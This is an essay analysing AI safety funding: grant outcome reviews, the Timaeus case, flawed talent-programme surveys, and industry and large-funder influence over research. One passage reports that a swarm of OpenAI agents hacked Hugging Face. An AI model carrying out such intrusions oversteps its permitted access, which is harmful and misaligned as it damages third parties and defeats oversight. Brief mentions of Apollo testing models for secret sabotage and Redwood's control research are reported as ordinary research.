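| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or beat expectations. If all six grants with unknown outcomes did too, the figure would be 74%. The range is wider when grants are weighted by size, from 41% to 76%, because the grants with unknown outcomes were larger than average. Sempere at first took a lack of information as a sign of failure, but follow-up enquiries showed that some of these grantees had produced unpublished or hard-to-find work.

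A $39,000 grant to Robert Miles for AI safety videos was rated more successful than expected. Average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere estimated the cost at 7 cents per view, or perhaps 30 cents after allowing for Miles's other income. Sempere noted that the videos' success really depended on whether they led to new researchers, donors or wider social change, which view counts don't measure. A $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow was rated as successful as expected, based largely on its organiser's account.

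"Expected" is also a loose standard, since Sempere sometimes found the fund's reasons for a grant opaque. If the managers had written forecasts, a reviewer could have compared the results with them. The overall success rate is hard to interpret too. Sempere found it disappointing but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk for hits-based giving. A fund that chose badly could have the same rate, because a huge success counts no more than a modest one.

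Sempere shared the full review with some of the fund's managers but did not publish it, partly to protect grantees who had taken reasonable risks and failed. That is considerate, but it means other donors can't check the judgments.

### Asking people what changed their careers

Much AI safety money goes to recruiting and training people, so funders ask those people what influenced them. In late 2020 Rose, who worked on Open Philanthropy's community-building grants, surveyed 217 people, most of them involved or interested in work to improve the long-term future. Respondents named the few things that had most increased the good they expected to do. Organisations received about 40% of the credit, conversations and other direct contact with individuals 30%, books and other writing 15%, and local groups and discussion platforms 10%.

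Before the survey, Open Philanthropy thought a few community-building projects might have had over 100 times as much impact as the rest. The differences in the survey results were much smaller. This is some evidence against relying on rare successes in community building, but respondents may be reluctant to give one influence 100 times as much credit as another, even if it had 100 times the effect.

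The larger problem is that Open Philanthropy mostly invited people whom it or its advisers knew and considered promising. Rose acknowledges that the results are mainly about success stories. If a student group inspires one future researcher and puts off two others, a survey like this will probably include only the one it inspired.

Surveys run by training programmes have a similar flaw. MATS asked its alumni whether their publications would have happened without it, and 78% of respondents said "possibly" or "probably" not. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, points out that only 46% of alumni replied and that "possibly" and "probably" are very different answers. MATS also reported that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. People with that much motivation might well have entered the field anyway, so the high share of alumni working in AI safety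 may partly reflect whom MATS admits.

### Following the applicants who narrowly missed

A better test is to compare applicants who barely got into a programme with those who just missed the cutoff. The two groups should be nearly alike, so a large difference between them later is probably due to the programme. Researchers call this a regression discontinuity design and have used it to study early-career science grants and a start-up accelerator.

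Suppose a programme admits everyone who scores at least 70. Of 40 people who scored 70 to 72, 24 work in AI safety 18 months later, and so do 16 of the 40 who scored 67 to 69. The programme's estimated effect is 20 percentage points, the difference between 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. Reporting only the 60% would overstate the effect, because many applicants enter the field without the programme. The groups are so small that the 95% interval is about −1 to 41 points, so the programme may have had no effect. Four similar programmes that pooled their data could narrow the interval to between 9 and 31. A full analysis would also correct for the small difference in scores between the groups.

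Thomas-Walters looked for such comparisons at 17 AI safety talent programmes and found none. No programme had published a randomised trial or a follow-up of rejected applicants either. The field has received at least $70 million. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, says that 25% of its graduates find impactful roles within six months, but doesn't define "impactful" or say how many people the figure covers. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only programme to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. A MATS representative replied that struggling programmes have more reason to pay for one, and that Coefficient Giving has studied MATS in detail without publishing the results. Coefficient has noticed that applicants for its careers funding track their outcomes in very different ways.

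Luck probably plays a large part in who is selected near the cutoff. In one exercise, a senior researcher compared early and later ratings of the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The average rating barely changed, but individual ratings moved a lot, with a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. One of the two strongest performers was initially rated "below average".

Comparing accepted applicants with near-misses would still need care, partly because rejected applicants often try again. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26% of roughly 2,200 applicants to its summer 2026 programme had applied before. If some near-misses get in later, or join a similar programme, the comparison will understate the programme's effect. It could also overstate the benefit to the field, since an alumnus may take a job that an equally good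 candidate would otherwise have filled. Checking this would require asking employers whom they would have hired instead.

The strongest objection came from a commenter who has worked with ML4Good, which runs training camps. They said that the top three people in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined, while this method compares the 15th person with the 16th. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Nobody has tested either claim. The method can therefore help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but not whether the programme should exist.

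MATS objected to another commenter's proposal to admit some applicants at random, because its mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows and because important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. A near-miss study uses old application scores and public career records, so it leaves mentors' choices alone and avoids much of the wait. ML4Good has since published an impact assessment and plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

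Funders could study their grants in the same way. When the Long-Term Future Fund raised its threshold in August 2023, it began rejecting projects with scores between 2.5 and 2.9 that it would have funded that spring. Comparing the funded and rejected projects in that range would give a rough idea of what the fund's money changed, if someone also checked which rejected projects found money elsewhere.

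### The grants that started Timaeus

In August 2023 four Manifund regrantors gave a total of $143,000 to a small team with a new research idea. The team hoped to better understand what AI systems learn by studying how structure forms inside a neural network during training. It became Timaeus, which received another $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) that autumn and $3.5 million from Coefficient in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, the new alignment organisation to which Coefficient gave $160 million.

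Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the first grants like an early investment in a start-up. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides that by the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023 to get a 53-fold return. By that measure, the $143,000 would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's regranting had cost in total.

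The result depends heavily on the 20% share, which Manifund considers conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. A 10% share would give $3.8 million. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the grant is conditional on hiring and computing needs. Counting only the guaranteed $108 million lowers the return to 36-fold and the value to about $5.15 million, just short of what the regranting had cost.

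A deeper flaw in the comparison with a start-up is that a company's valuation estimates the profits its owners will receive, while Resolution's $160 million is money it will spend. That money is a cost of the research, since Coefficient could have spent it on something else, and the benefit depends on what the research achieves.

#### What the money achieved

In its Manifund application for its first grants, Timaeus proposed six months of work to find out whether its approach was viable, with papers as the measure of progress. After four months, it reported several papers and concluded that the approach was viable. It also revised one of its ideas, and no longer predicted that all structure forms in the distinct stages its theory describes. The regrantors got roughly what they had paid for, although Timaeus was assessing the viability of its own approach.

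The evidence for intermediate outcomes is weaker. The team had expected to produce concrete new alignment techniques within two years. When Resolution launched in 2026, it described Timaeus as one of the few groups to connect pure theory with practical uses in models with billions of parameters. It also said that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet changed how deep learning works in the most advanced systems, and that all of its own research bets could fail. There is no evidence yet about the effect on catastrophic risk.

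Timaeus might also have started without Manifund. The team had already applied to SFF, which gave it more than three times as much money a few months later. Jesse Hoogland, a founder, says Manifund's support let the team start months earlier. That head start is the best-supported counterfactual effect of the grants. Manifund argues that even three months could matter greatly when AI is advancing fast. That may be true, but three months of a small team's research are worth far less than a fifth of Resolution.

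Others can also claim part of the credit. Hoogland also told MATS that the programme had probably sped up the team's research agenda by more than a year. Ryan Kidd of MATS was one of the four regrantors, so the same success counts towards the record of two programmes he is involved in.

#### Counting only the successes

Manifund argues that because giving is hits-based, a few successes can prove the value of its programme. This argument holds if the successes did enough good to outweigh the cost of everything else and no other grant did serious harm. But testing it requires measuring how much good they did, and for several of its examples Manifund relies mainly on how much money the grantee raised later.

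A few successes are also weak evidence that the regrantors chose well. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants to 201 projects. If each project had a 2% chance of later attracting a very large grant, whatever its quality, there would be a 98% chance of at least one such success, and about four on average. Someone choosing at random from the same proposals would therefore be likely to have successes to report too. To show skill, Manifund would need to compare its whole portfolio with similar projects that its regrantors turned down.

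Successes are also easier to recognise afterwards. Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* (2023) named a $310,000 grant to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, as its "grant of the month". It listed what later became Timaeus further down, among the other new grants. Manifund now considers the Apollo grant less exciting than some of its others, because Apollo already had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF.

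#### Why later funding is weak evidence

Later funding would be stronger evidence of a project's quality if many funders had decided independently. Suppose each funder backs 60% of good projects and 20% of weak ones. If a project starts with a 50% chance of being good, one funder's support raises that chance to 75%. Support from three funders who judge independently raises it to 96%. If the second and third simply follow the first, it stays at 75%.

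Timaeus is close to the single-funder case. Coefficient supplied nearly all of its later money. Coefficient was also Resolution's only funder at the start, and confirmed that grant six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient's staff may have judged the research correctly. But a nonprofit can keep growing as long as its main funder believes in it, so if the staff overrate this kind of theory, the 53-fold return reflects their mistake.

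Manifund suggests that donors consider which regrantors have had the best returns when choosing where to give. If donors measure returns by later funding, regrantors will do best by guessing what Coefficient will support next, even though part of the case for regranting is that individuals notice projects that large funders miss. It would be fairer to test the 2023 grants by having researchers with no ties to Coefficient or Resolution compare Timaeus's work with what similar teams produced without Manifund's money.

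## How a company or a large funder comes to shape what is funded

Researchers with no ties to Coefficient or an AI company are hard to find, because many people in AI safety depend on Coefficient's grants, run experiments on models that a company lets them use, or hope to work for an AI company. A grant portfolio can therefore come to favour a dominant actor's interests without anyone ordering it. What is funded depends partly on who pays, who controls access to the models, where the donors' wealth comes from and which topics the largest funder prefers.

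### Money from the companies

AI companies pay for some outside research directly. In February 2026 OpenAI promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. The UK government's AI Security Institute created the fund and runs it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million available. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, public research bodies and philanthropic funders as other supporters.

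OpenAI says its money won't affect which projects the institute selects, a promise that a later section examines. Even if OpenAI keeps its word, managers who hope for another contribution have a reason not to embarrass it. The choice of fund also matters, because the Alignment Project covers fields such as game theory, cryptography and computational complexity, where researchers rarely find fault with a particular company.

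Suppose donors spend $10 million a year on alignment research and $10 million on audits of AI companies. The companies then add $5 million for alignment research alone. Audits still receive $10 million, but their share of the total falls from 50% to 40%. The extra money does harm only if it draws researchers or other donors away from audits.

The fund has good reasons to take OpenAI's money. In Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI argues that outside teams can pursue ideas that don't fit any one company's plans, including ideas that would matter if today's main methods stopped working. Projects typically get between £50,000 and £1 million, so OpenAI's contribution could pay for several that the fund would otherwise have to refuse.

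The AI Safety Fund has closer ties to its donors. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum, set it up in late 2023 with philanthropists including Jaan Tallinn. It has more than $10 million. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, a separate nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund at first, but Meridian said in June 2025 that it would close. The Forum has since announced new grantees itself. The fund therefore lost an outside manager that put some distance between donors and decisions, though there is no sign that the companies wanted Meridian removed.

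The OpenAI Foundation is far larger than either fund, and it both controls OpenAI and owns about a quarter of it. Observer valued the stake at around $130 billion in March 2026. The foundation may give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, which is roughly 0.2% of that stake, so research that lowered OpenAI's value by 0.2% would cost it about as much as those grants. Bret Taylor chairs both the foundation and OpenAI.

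The foundation's programme on AI resilience covers model safety, protecting young users and preparing for biological threats. OpenAI could welcome all of this work, since none of it requires the company to slow down. But Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient, told Ben Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the areas the two funders choose overlap a good deal. This overlap makes the foundation's choice of topics weak evidence of bias, although Coefficient has its own ties to the industry.

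It is too early to judge the OpenAI Foundation by its grants. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that OpenAI's nonprofit gave away only $7.6 million in 2024. The foundation has promised $25 billion for health and AI resilience without setting a deadline.

### Access, computing credits and jobs

AI companies can also offer researchers things that an ordinary donor can't. In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered grants of up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training and adapting models. The company had recently released two models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. The research directions it suggested in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) mostly concern open-weight models.

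Credits change which projects look cost-effective to other funders. Suppose two teams each ask for $100,000 from the fund in the earlier worked case, whose bar is 0.5 units of value per $100,000. One team would spend half the money on computing to study whether a model's safeguards survive later training, a project worth 0.4 units. The other would study AI companies' legal liability, a project worth 0.45 units. Neither project meets the bar.

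If the first team gets $50,000 in credits, the fund pays only the other $50,000. The return on its money doubles to 0.8 units per $100,000, and the grant passes. The legal project is still more valuable, but its team has no use for credits. The fund has spent its own money well, but if several companies offer credits and none pays for legal research, the whole field will move towards experiments on models.

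Thinking Machines included some uncomfortable questions in its list. It asked how far a determined attacker could strip a model of its safeguards, and what harm an open model lets people do that they could not do already. A company that had just released open models would need the answers for its own sake, and outsiders benefit if the researchers publish them. Thinking Machines also said the list was deliberately incomplete.

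Companies also offer training and the prospect of a job. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship pays outside researchers from September 2026 to February 2027 and gives them computing support and mentors from OpenAI's staff, but not access to its internal systems. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026), the company set priority areas including robustness, oversight of AI agents and severe misuse, and it expects each fellow to produce a paper, benchmark or dataset. A fellow who wants a job at OpenAI has a reason to choose a project that a mentor there will admire. The paper then counts as a track record when the fellow applies to other funders.

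Some funders count a job at an AI company as a success in itself. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists training programmes with alumni at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the achievements of philanthropy. If programmes compete for grants by placing people at these companies, they will tend to teach what the companies look for when hiring. Even a funder with no wish to please the companies might want safety researchers there, because they can work directly on the most advanced systems.

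Groups that test AI models need access most of all. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the work, the four groups can see intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each group has its own task, and Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them.

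The access has limits. In Apollo's case, six specialists will work for four months and publish two reports. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* says that OpenAI can withhold material for security or technical reasons or to protect its intellectual property. OpenAI can also have confidential data and some evidence removed from the reports, but it can't remove a conclusion for being unfavourable. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ* says that Apollo gets information only for agreed tasks and may speak to only a limited group of employees.

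These agreements can affect grants that OpenAI has no part in. A grantmaker comparing two proposals to test OpenAI's models would reasonably prefer the team with access, because it can find problems that outsiders would miss. That team then builds a stronger record, which makes it look better in the next round. By choosing which evaluators get access, a company helps decide which ones other people will fund. Evaluators who want access again also have a reason to soften their criticism.

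No company could safely give its source code to every group that asked, so someone has to choose which groups get access. OpenAI also linked the agreements to its commitment to the White House to accept independent assessments. An outsider would need to know which groups OpenAI turned down, and why, to tell whether it was choosing convenient evaluators.

### Wealth held in AI shares

Some of the field's largest donors own part of the companies that their grantees study. Tallinn, the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), for example, owns a reportedly large stake in Anthropic. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave many more people the means to become large donors.

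| Source of money | Approximate value | Who decides how to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI | $130 billion | The foundation, whose chair also chairs OpenAI |
| Pledges by Anthropic's seven founders | $112 billion | Each founder |
| Pledges by Anthropic's staff, plus the company's matching shares | $76 billion | The employees who made the pledges |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | Anthropic |

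Anthropic's founders have promised 80% of their equity. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values that equity at the offer price of $83 a share, while UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch estimates based on about $95 a share. Anthropic adds three shares for every share that longer-serving employees donate, and one for every share that newer employees donate. About half of its staff take part, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

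If the four sources don't overlap, they add up to about $400 billion, the same figure that Berger gave for the coming wave in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*. Berger thought donors might spend 10% a year, or $40 billion. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford who spoke alongside him, pointed out that in earlier waves even the wealthy tended to give only 1% to 1.5% a year. At that rate the total would be $4 billion to $6 billion a year, spread over every cause. If a tenth of the lower figure, or $400 million, went to AI safety, it would still match what Coefficient gave to the field in 2025.

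Most of this money has yet to arrive. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

#### When the budget follows the share price

These sums can change quickly. In early 2026, when Anthropic was valued at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion. By the listing in November, the pledges were worth about three times as much.

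The value of the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund would swing even more. The fund starts with 5% of the company's shares, and Anthropic's board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. At $83 a share, the fund's 850 million shares are worth about $71 billion. If the price rose 50% to the next threshold, $124.50, and the board added the 2%, the fund would hold 7% of the company, or 1,190 million shares, and its value would more than double to $148 billion. Anthropic has ruled out spending the fund on lobbying or political giving, but has not yet explained how it will govern the fund.

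Such swings are most dangerous for funders who support scrutiny. Redwood Research is a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems safe even if they try to get around their controls. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach.

Redwood was ready because Coefficient had supported it for years. Redwood's first four grants, worth $9.42 million, came from Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, which followed them with $10.7 million over 18 months. In November 2025 Coefficient gave $36 million, and after the investigation its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years, according to Coefficient Giving. The grants and the recommended funding total over $126 million.

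Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, uses the case to argue that independent scrutiny is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its funding depends on what the AI companies are worth. The argument applies better to money that has yet to arrive than to Redwood's existing grants. Most of Coefficient's money has come from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, so a fall in OpenAI's value would not directly reduce those grants, though Good Ventures' Anthropic shares complicate this, as a later section explains.

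The size of the effect depends on the look-through share, which is the part of a fund's money that depends on one original source of wealth, traced through any intermediaries:

> percentage change in budget = look-through share × percentage change in the value of the shares

This holds if donors give away a fixed percentage of their wealth each year and other income stays the same. Suppose a fund spends $50 million a year on auditing AI companies, and $40 million of that comes from donors whose wealth is all in one company's shares, so its look-through share is 80%. If the share price halves after a serious accident, when the company most needs auditing, those donors give $20 million instead of $40 million, and the fund's budget falls by 40% to $30 million.

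Rising share prices have the opposite effect, which could be useful because investors may bid up AI companies when the technology is advancing fastest. Donors can also keep their funding from depending on share prices by selling shares early, paying for several years at once, or giving a charity enough cash to get through a bad year. Anthropic's staff can't do most of this until they are free to sell their shares.

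#### Whether shareholders avoid funding critics

The source of donors' wealth may also influence which projects they fund. Transformer quotes a forum user who expected donors from the industry to be reluctant to "bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer also describes MIRI and two campaign groups, PauseAI and Evitable, as unlikely to receive much of the money from Anthropic shares. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of serving Anthropic's interests and refusing to fund her group for that reason.

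Tallinn has a stake in Anthropic, so SFF's $1.6 million recommendation for MIRI doesn't fit this prediction. But Tallinn relies on outside evaluators, whereas Anthropic's employees may choose grants themselves. Coefficient's refusal doesn't prove Elmore's accusation, because Coefficient may have thought that PauseAI US would achieve little.

Personal ties are easier to document than motives. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one San Francisco conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how donations can do the most good. That was over twice as many as from four rival AI companies combined. Karnofsky has written that Anthropic's staff could become a major source of donations for nonprofits that might review the company. Anthropic's safety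 policy requires such reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but a nonprofit that relies on donations from Anthropic employees could comply and still worry about upsetting those donors.

Friends can agree without either trying to please the other. Many people joined Anthropic because they already cared about AI safety, and they might have favoured the same charities if they had never owned shares in the company. Berger rejects the idea that Coefficient is "the Anthropic Foundation". Shareholders may also be glad to fund scrutiny of a rival, so a bias towards Anthropic could show up as generous funding for audits of OpenAI.

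### One very large philanthropic funder

Through 2024, Good Ventures probably supplied more than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety, most of it through Coefficient, though the exact share is uncertain. The wiki EA Crux Project's *Longtermist Funders* puts Coefficient's share at about 55%, or $65 million a year, which implies a total of about $118 million. Coefficient has estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies a total of $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, so the two estimates must cover very different things. Coefficient says only that it and Good Ventures provide "a concentrated share". Manifund's figures for 2025 put Coefficient's share at about three quarters.

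Coefficient's funding sources are becoming more varied. It directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). Its partnerships team advises more than 20 individual donors on AI safety, but donors who follow that advice don't add an independent judgment about what to fund.

#### What Good Ventures leaves out

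A dominant funder affects the field partly through what it won't support. Coefficient says it sometimes finds outstanding projects that Good Ventures declines to fund, such as some conservative groups working on AI policy. A group can ask other funders if a small one declines, but few others may be able to pay if the one that declines has most of the money.

Coefficient says it can typically offer outside donors grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, meaning the least valuable ones Good Ventures still makes. A single fund that could pay for anything would move money from the weaker grants to the stronger ones until this gap closed. If Good Ventures could move $1 million this way, the gain would equal another $1 million to $4 million of its marginal grants.

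That calculation probably overstates the loss from the exclusions. Coefficient was writing to attract new donors, and part of the extra value depends on who gives the money. A conservative donor gives a conservative group credibility among conservatives that Good Ventures could not provide, however much it gave.

Many of Coefficient's top grantees also want most of their income to come from other donors. If a think tank won't take more than half its budget from Good Ventures, and other donors give it $400,000, Good Ventures can add at most $400,000. Another $100,000 from other donors lets Good Ventures give another $100,000, so a small donor can increase the think tank's budget by twice what it gives. A group that can't find other donors stays small, even if Coefficient thinks highly of it.

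#### How preferences spread

Requests for proposals show potential applicants what a funder prefers. In the guide to its technical AI safety call, Open Philanthropy (2025) described 21 research areas, marking its favourites with a star and topics that would face a high bar with a dagger. It encouraged applicants considering more than one area to avoid the dagger topics and ideally choose a starred one.

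Suppose 100 researchers are looking for money, and 30 of them would normally propose work on the topics starred in a large funder's guide. After reading the guide, 60 do. A smaller fund receives the same 100 proposals and supports a fifth of them without regard to topic. It now pays for 12 starred projects instead of 6, though its own criteria haven't changed. A few years later, the starred topics have more published papers, more experienced researchers and more people qualified to review proposals, which gives every funder better reasons to choose them.

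A record of rejected applications would miss most of this effect, because the researchers who changed topic never submitted their original ideas. The guide still helped applicants avoid spending weeks on hopeless proposals. The stars may also have marked the best topics, in which case the other funders' portfolios improved, but those funders would have followed a bad list just as readily.

Support for a research group can also look broader than it is when the dominant funder provides most of the money. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the group's main supporters. Coefficient had recommended $28.7 million over three years, according to Longterm Wiki (2026). If the total was only slightly above $30 million, about 95% of it came from Coefficient. A donor who took the list as a sign of broad agreement would then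 be relying mainly on one funder's opinion.

Berger expects new donors to be more independent. About half of the coming wealth belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which he says won't defer to Coefficient. He puts overall deference at "well under 50 percent". The donors most interested in AI safety may defer more than others, since Coefficient has far more experience with it than almost anyone else they could ask.

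#### Two thirds of a year's grants

One funder's choices can shift where the field's money goes in a single year. *Brief analysis of OP technical AI safety funding* found that 68% of the technical AI safety money Open Philanthropy had recorded for 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do. The analyst worried that such work would show when dangerous systems had arrived without stopping anyone from building them.

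The 68% figure is rough. It covers $28 million in grants, and the analyst spent a few hours on it, sorted most grants by name alone and warned of errors. It also covers only part of the year. About $9 million had gone to other topics, and the analyst projected $10.8 million for them over the full year, which suggests about ten months of data. Most of the evaluation grants came from a single request for proposals on benchmarks for language models, so the 68% reflects that request more than a lasting preference.

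Funding for technical work other than evaluations fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, a drop of 83% in two years. Some of the drop may reflect timing, because a multi-year grant can appear in the records all in one year.

A large funder's mistake seems a simpler explanation for the episode than a favour to AI companies, though the companies might well prefer benchmarks to research that would restrict them. Few other funders had enough money to correct the mistake. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that the work had been short of grantmakers and that the team had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. The funder later admitted that it had been slow to act on the rising value of technical safety research and was trying to catch up. It was glad that another fund, AISTOF, had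 been paying for such work independently. Coefficient's later grants to Redwood and Resolution went far beyond benchmarks.

#### The case for a single large funder

Coefficient's defenders can point out that there was hardly a field to distort when Coefficient began. Berger told Smith that the technical expertise built at groups like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy. Governments have since founded AI safety institutes but have struggled to keep staff, and Berger doesn't think companies should regulate themselves.

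Coefficient can also point to results. It supported Cybench and LAB-Bench, which evaluators use to check advanced models for dangerous hacking and biological abilities before release. It funded Epoch AI, whose data on AI progress the UK government has cited. The UK's AI Security Institute now also pursues Redwood's research on controlling untrustworthy AI systems. Coefficient's size helped with some of this, because a funder that expects to last for years can support a new organisation through several rounds of growth.

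Coefficient chose these examples itself, and nobody knows how many of the projects would have found other donors. The case that its money made a difference is stronger for the early grants, when almost nobody else was funding such work, than for grants in 2026, when several funders expect to give $100 million or more. Reich, a longstanding critic of large-scale philanthropy, still sees a role for organisations like Coefficient. He says wealthy donors want to be effective, to spend their money within their lifetimes and to avoid hiring a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. Giving through an organisation that already has the staff is one way to achieve all three.

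### New money and a few established groups

More donors won't necessarily mean more variety, since they can support only organisations that exist. In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht argues that this is already a problem in US politics. Only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups have experienced political staff and connections in Congress, so Anthropic had few to choose from when it looked for one to support. The groups that receive money gain influence and a track record, which help them raise more.

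Leicht thinks these groups have committed to a single strategy. His example is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law and strengthened the federal body that tests AI models. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development, as the industry had long wanted. Prominent safety groups rejected the deal, and one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan.

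Leicht admits that he liked the bill, and he doesn't blame the groups for choosing a strategy. They may have been right that waiting would bring a better law. He is more concerned that politicians who care about AI safety but want a different compromise will find no established group to back them. Donors who disagree with the current strategy also have no established group to fund, so they can support groups they have doubts about, keep their money, or pay to start new ones.

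The example also shows that concentration can exist without industry capture. The dominant advocacy groups opposed a bill that gave AI companies something they badly wanted, and called the bill a case of industry capture. If the groups' strategy is wrong, new donors who add to their budgets will make the mistake larger. Leicht wants donors to build a wider range of organisations before the money arrives, which means funding groups that don't yet have a record to judge.

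## Evidence that the source of money changes research

AI companies and large funders have the means to steer research, but showing that their money changes it is harder. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and food science, where researchers have studied company funding since the mid-1990s.

Money can affect the results and conclusions of a study, the questions researchers ask, and what they publish or say in public. Suppose an AI company pays a university team to find out whether users become dependent on its chatbot. The team might choose a test that the chatbot will probably pass. It might study lonely users and ignore the chatbot's design. It might also find a problem and never publish it.

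A company may also fund people who already agree with it. Suppose that half of 100 researchers think the company's safety methods work and half doubt it. The company funds 20 of them, 18 of whom already think the methods work. In a later survey, 90% of the funded researchers would support the methods, compared with 40% of the others, even though nobody had changed their mind. The selection still affects the field, because if each funded researcher can now write two papers a year while the others write one, the share of papers that favour the company rises from 50% to 57%.

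### Drug trials

The strongest evidence on results comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues published by Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence. The review combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

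| Outcome | Rate in company-sponsored studies ÷ rate in others | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies found the same. The evidence on harms is too limited to show whether the two groups differ.

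Poor methods don't seem to explain the gap. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. The sponsored studies were better at blinding (keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment). A reviewer using a standard checklist of study quality would therefore have missed the bias.

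One likely explanation is the choice of comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview of clinical trials in which most of the company-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, a different dose of the same drug, or another drug from the same company. A company can run such a trial perfectly and still avoid finding out whether a rival's drug works better. Tests of AI models could have the same flaw if a careful team tried only weak attacks on a model's safeguards.

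A more innocent explanation is that companies pay for trials of products they already expect to work. That could account for better results, but it doesn't easily explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often. The evidence for that mismatch comes from only six papers.

The effect may also vary between fields. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 earlier studies of surgery. Five found a link between sponsorship and positive results, and six did not. Only two of the 11 had searched for trials systematically, and neither found a link. Some of these studies may have been too small to detect one. Even so, the mixed results are reason enough not to apply Cochrane's ratio of 1.27 to AI safety grants.

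### The sugar industry and a public funder's priorities

Companies can also influence which questions researchers ask. Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 articles on this in 2018. In 19 of them, companies tended to favour research on things they could sell, according to the University of Sydney (2018), where Fabbri worked. Of the rest, ten used surveys and interviews with researchers, and seven used internal company documents.

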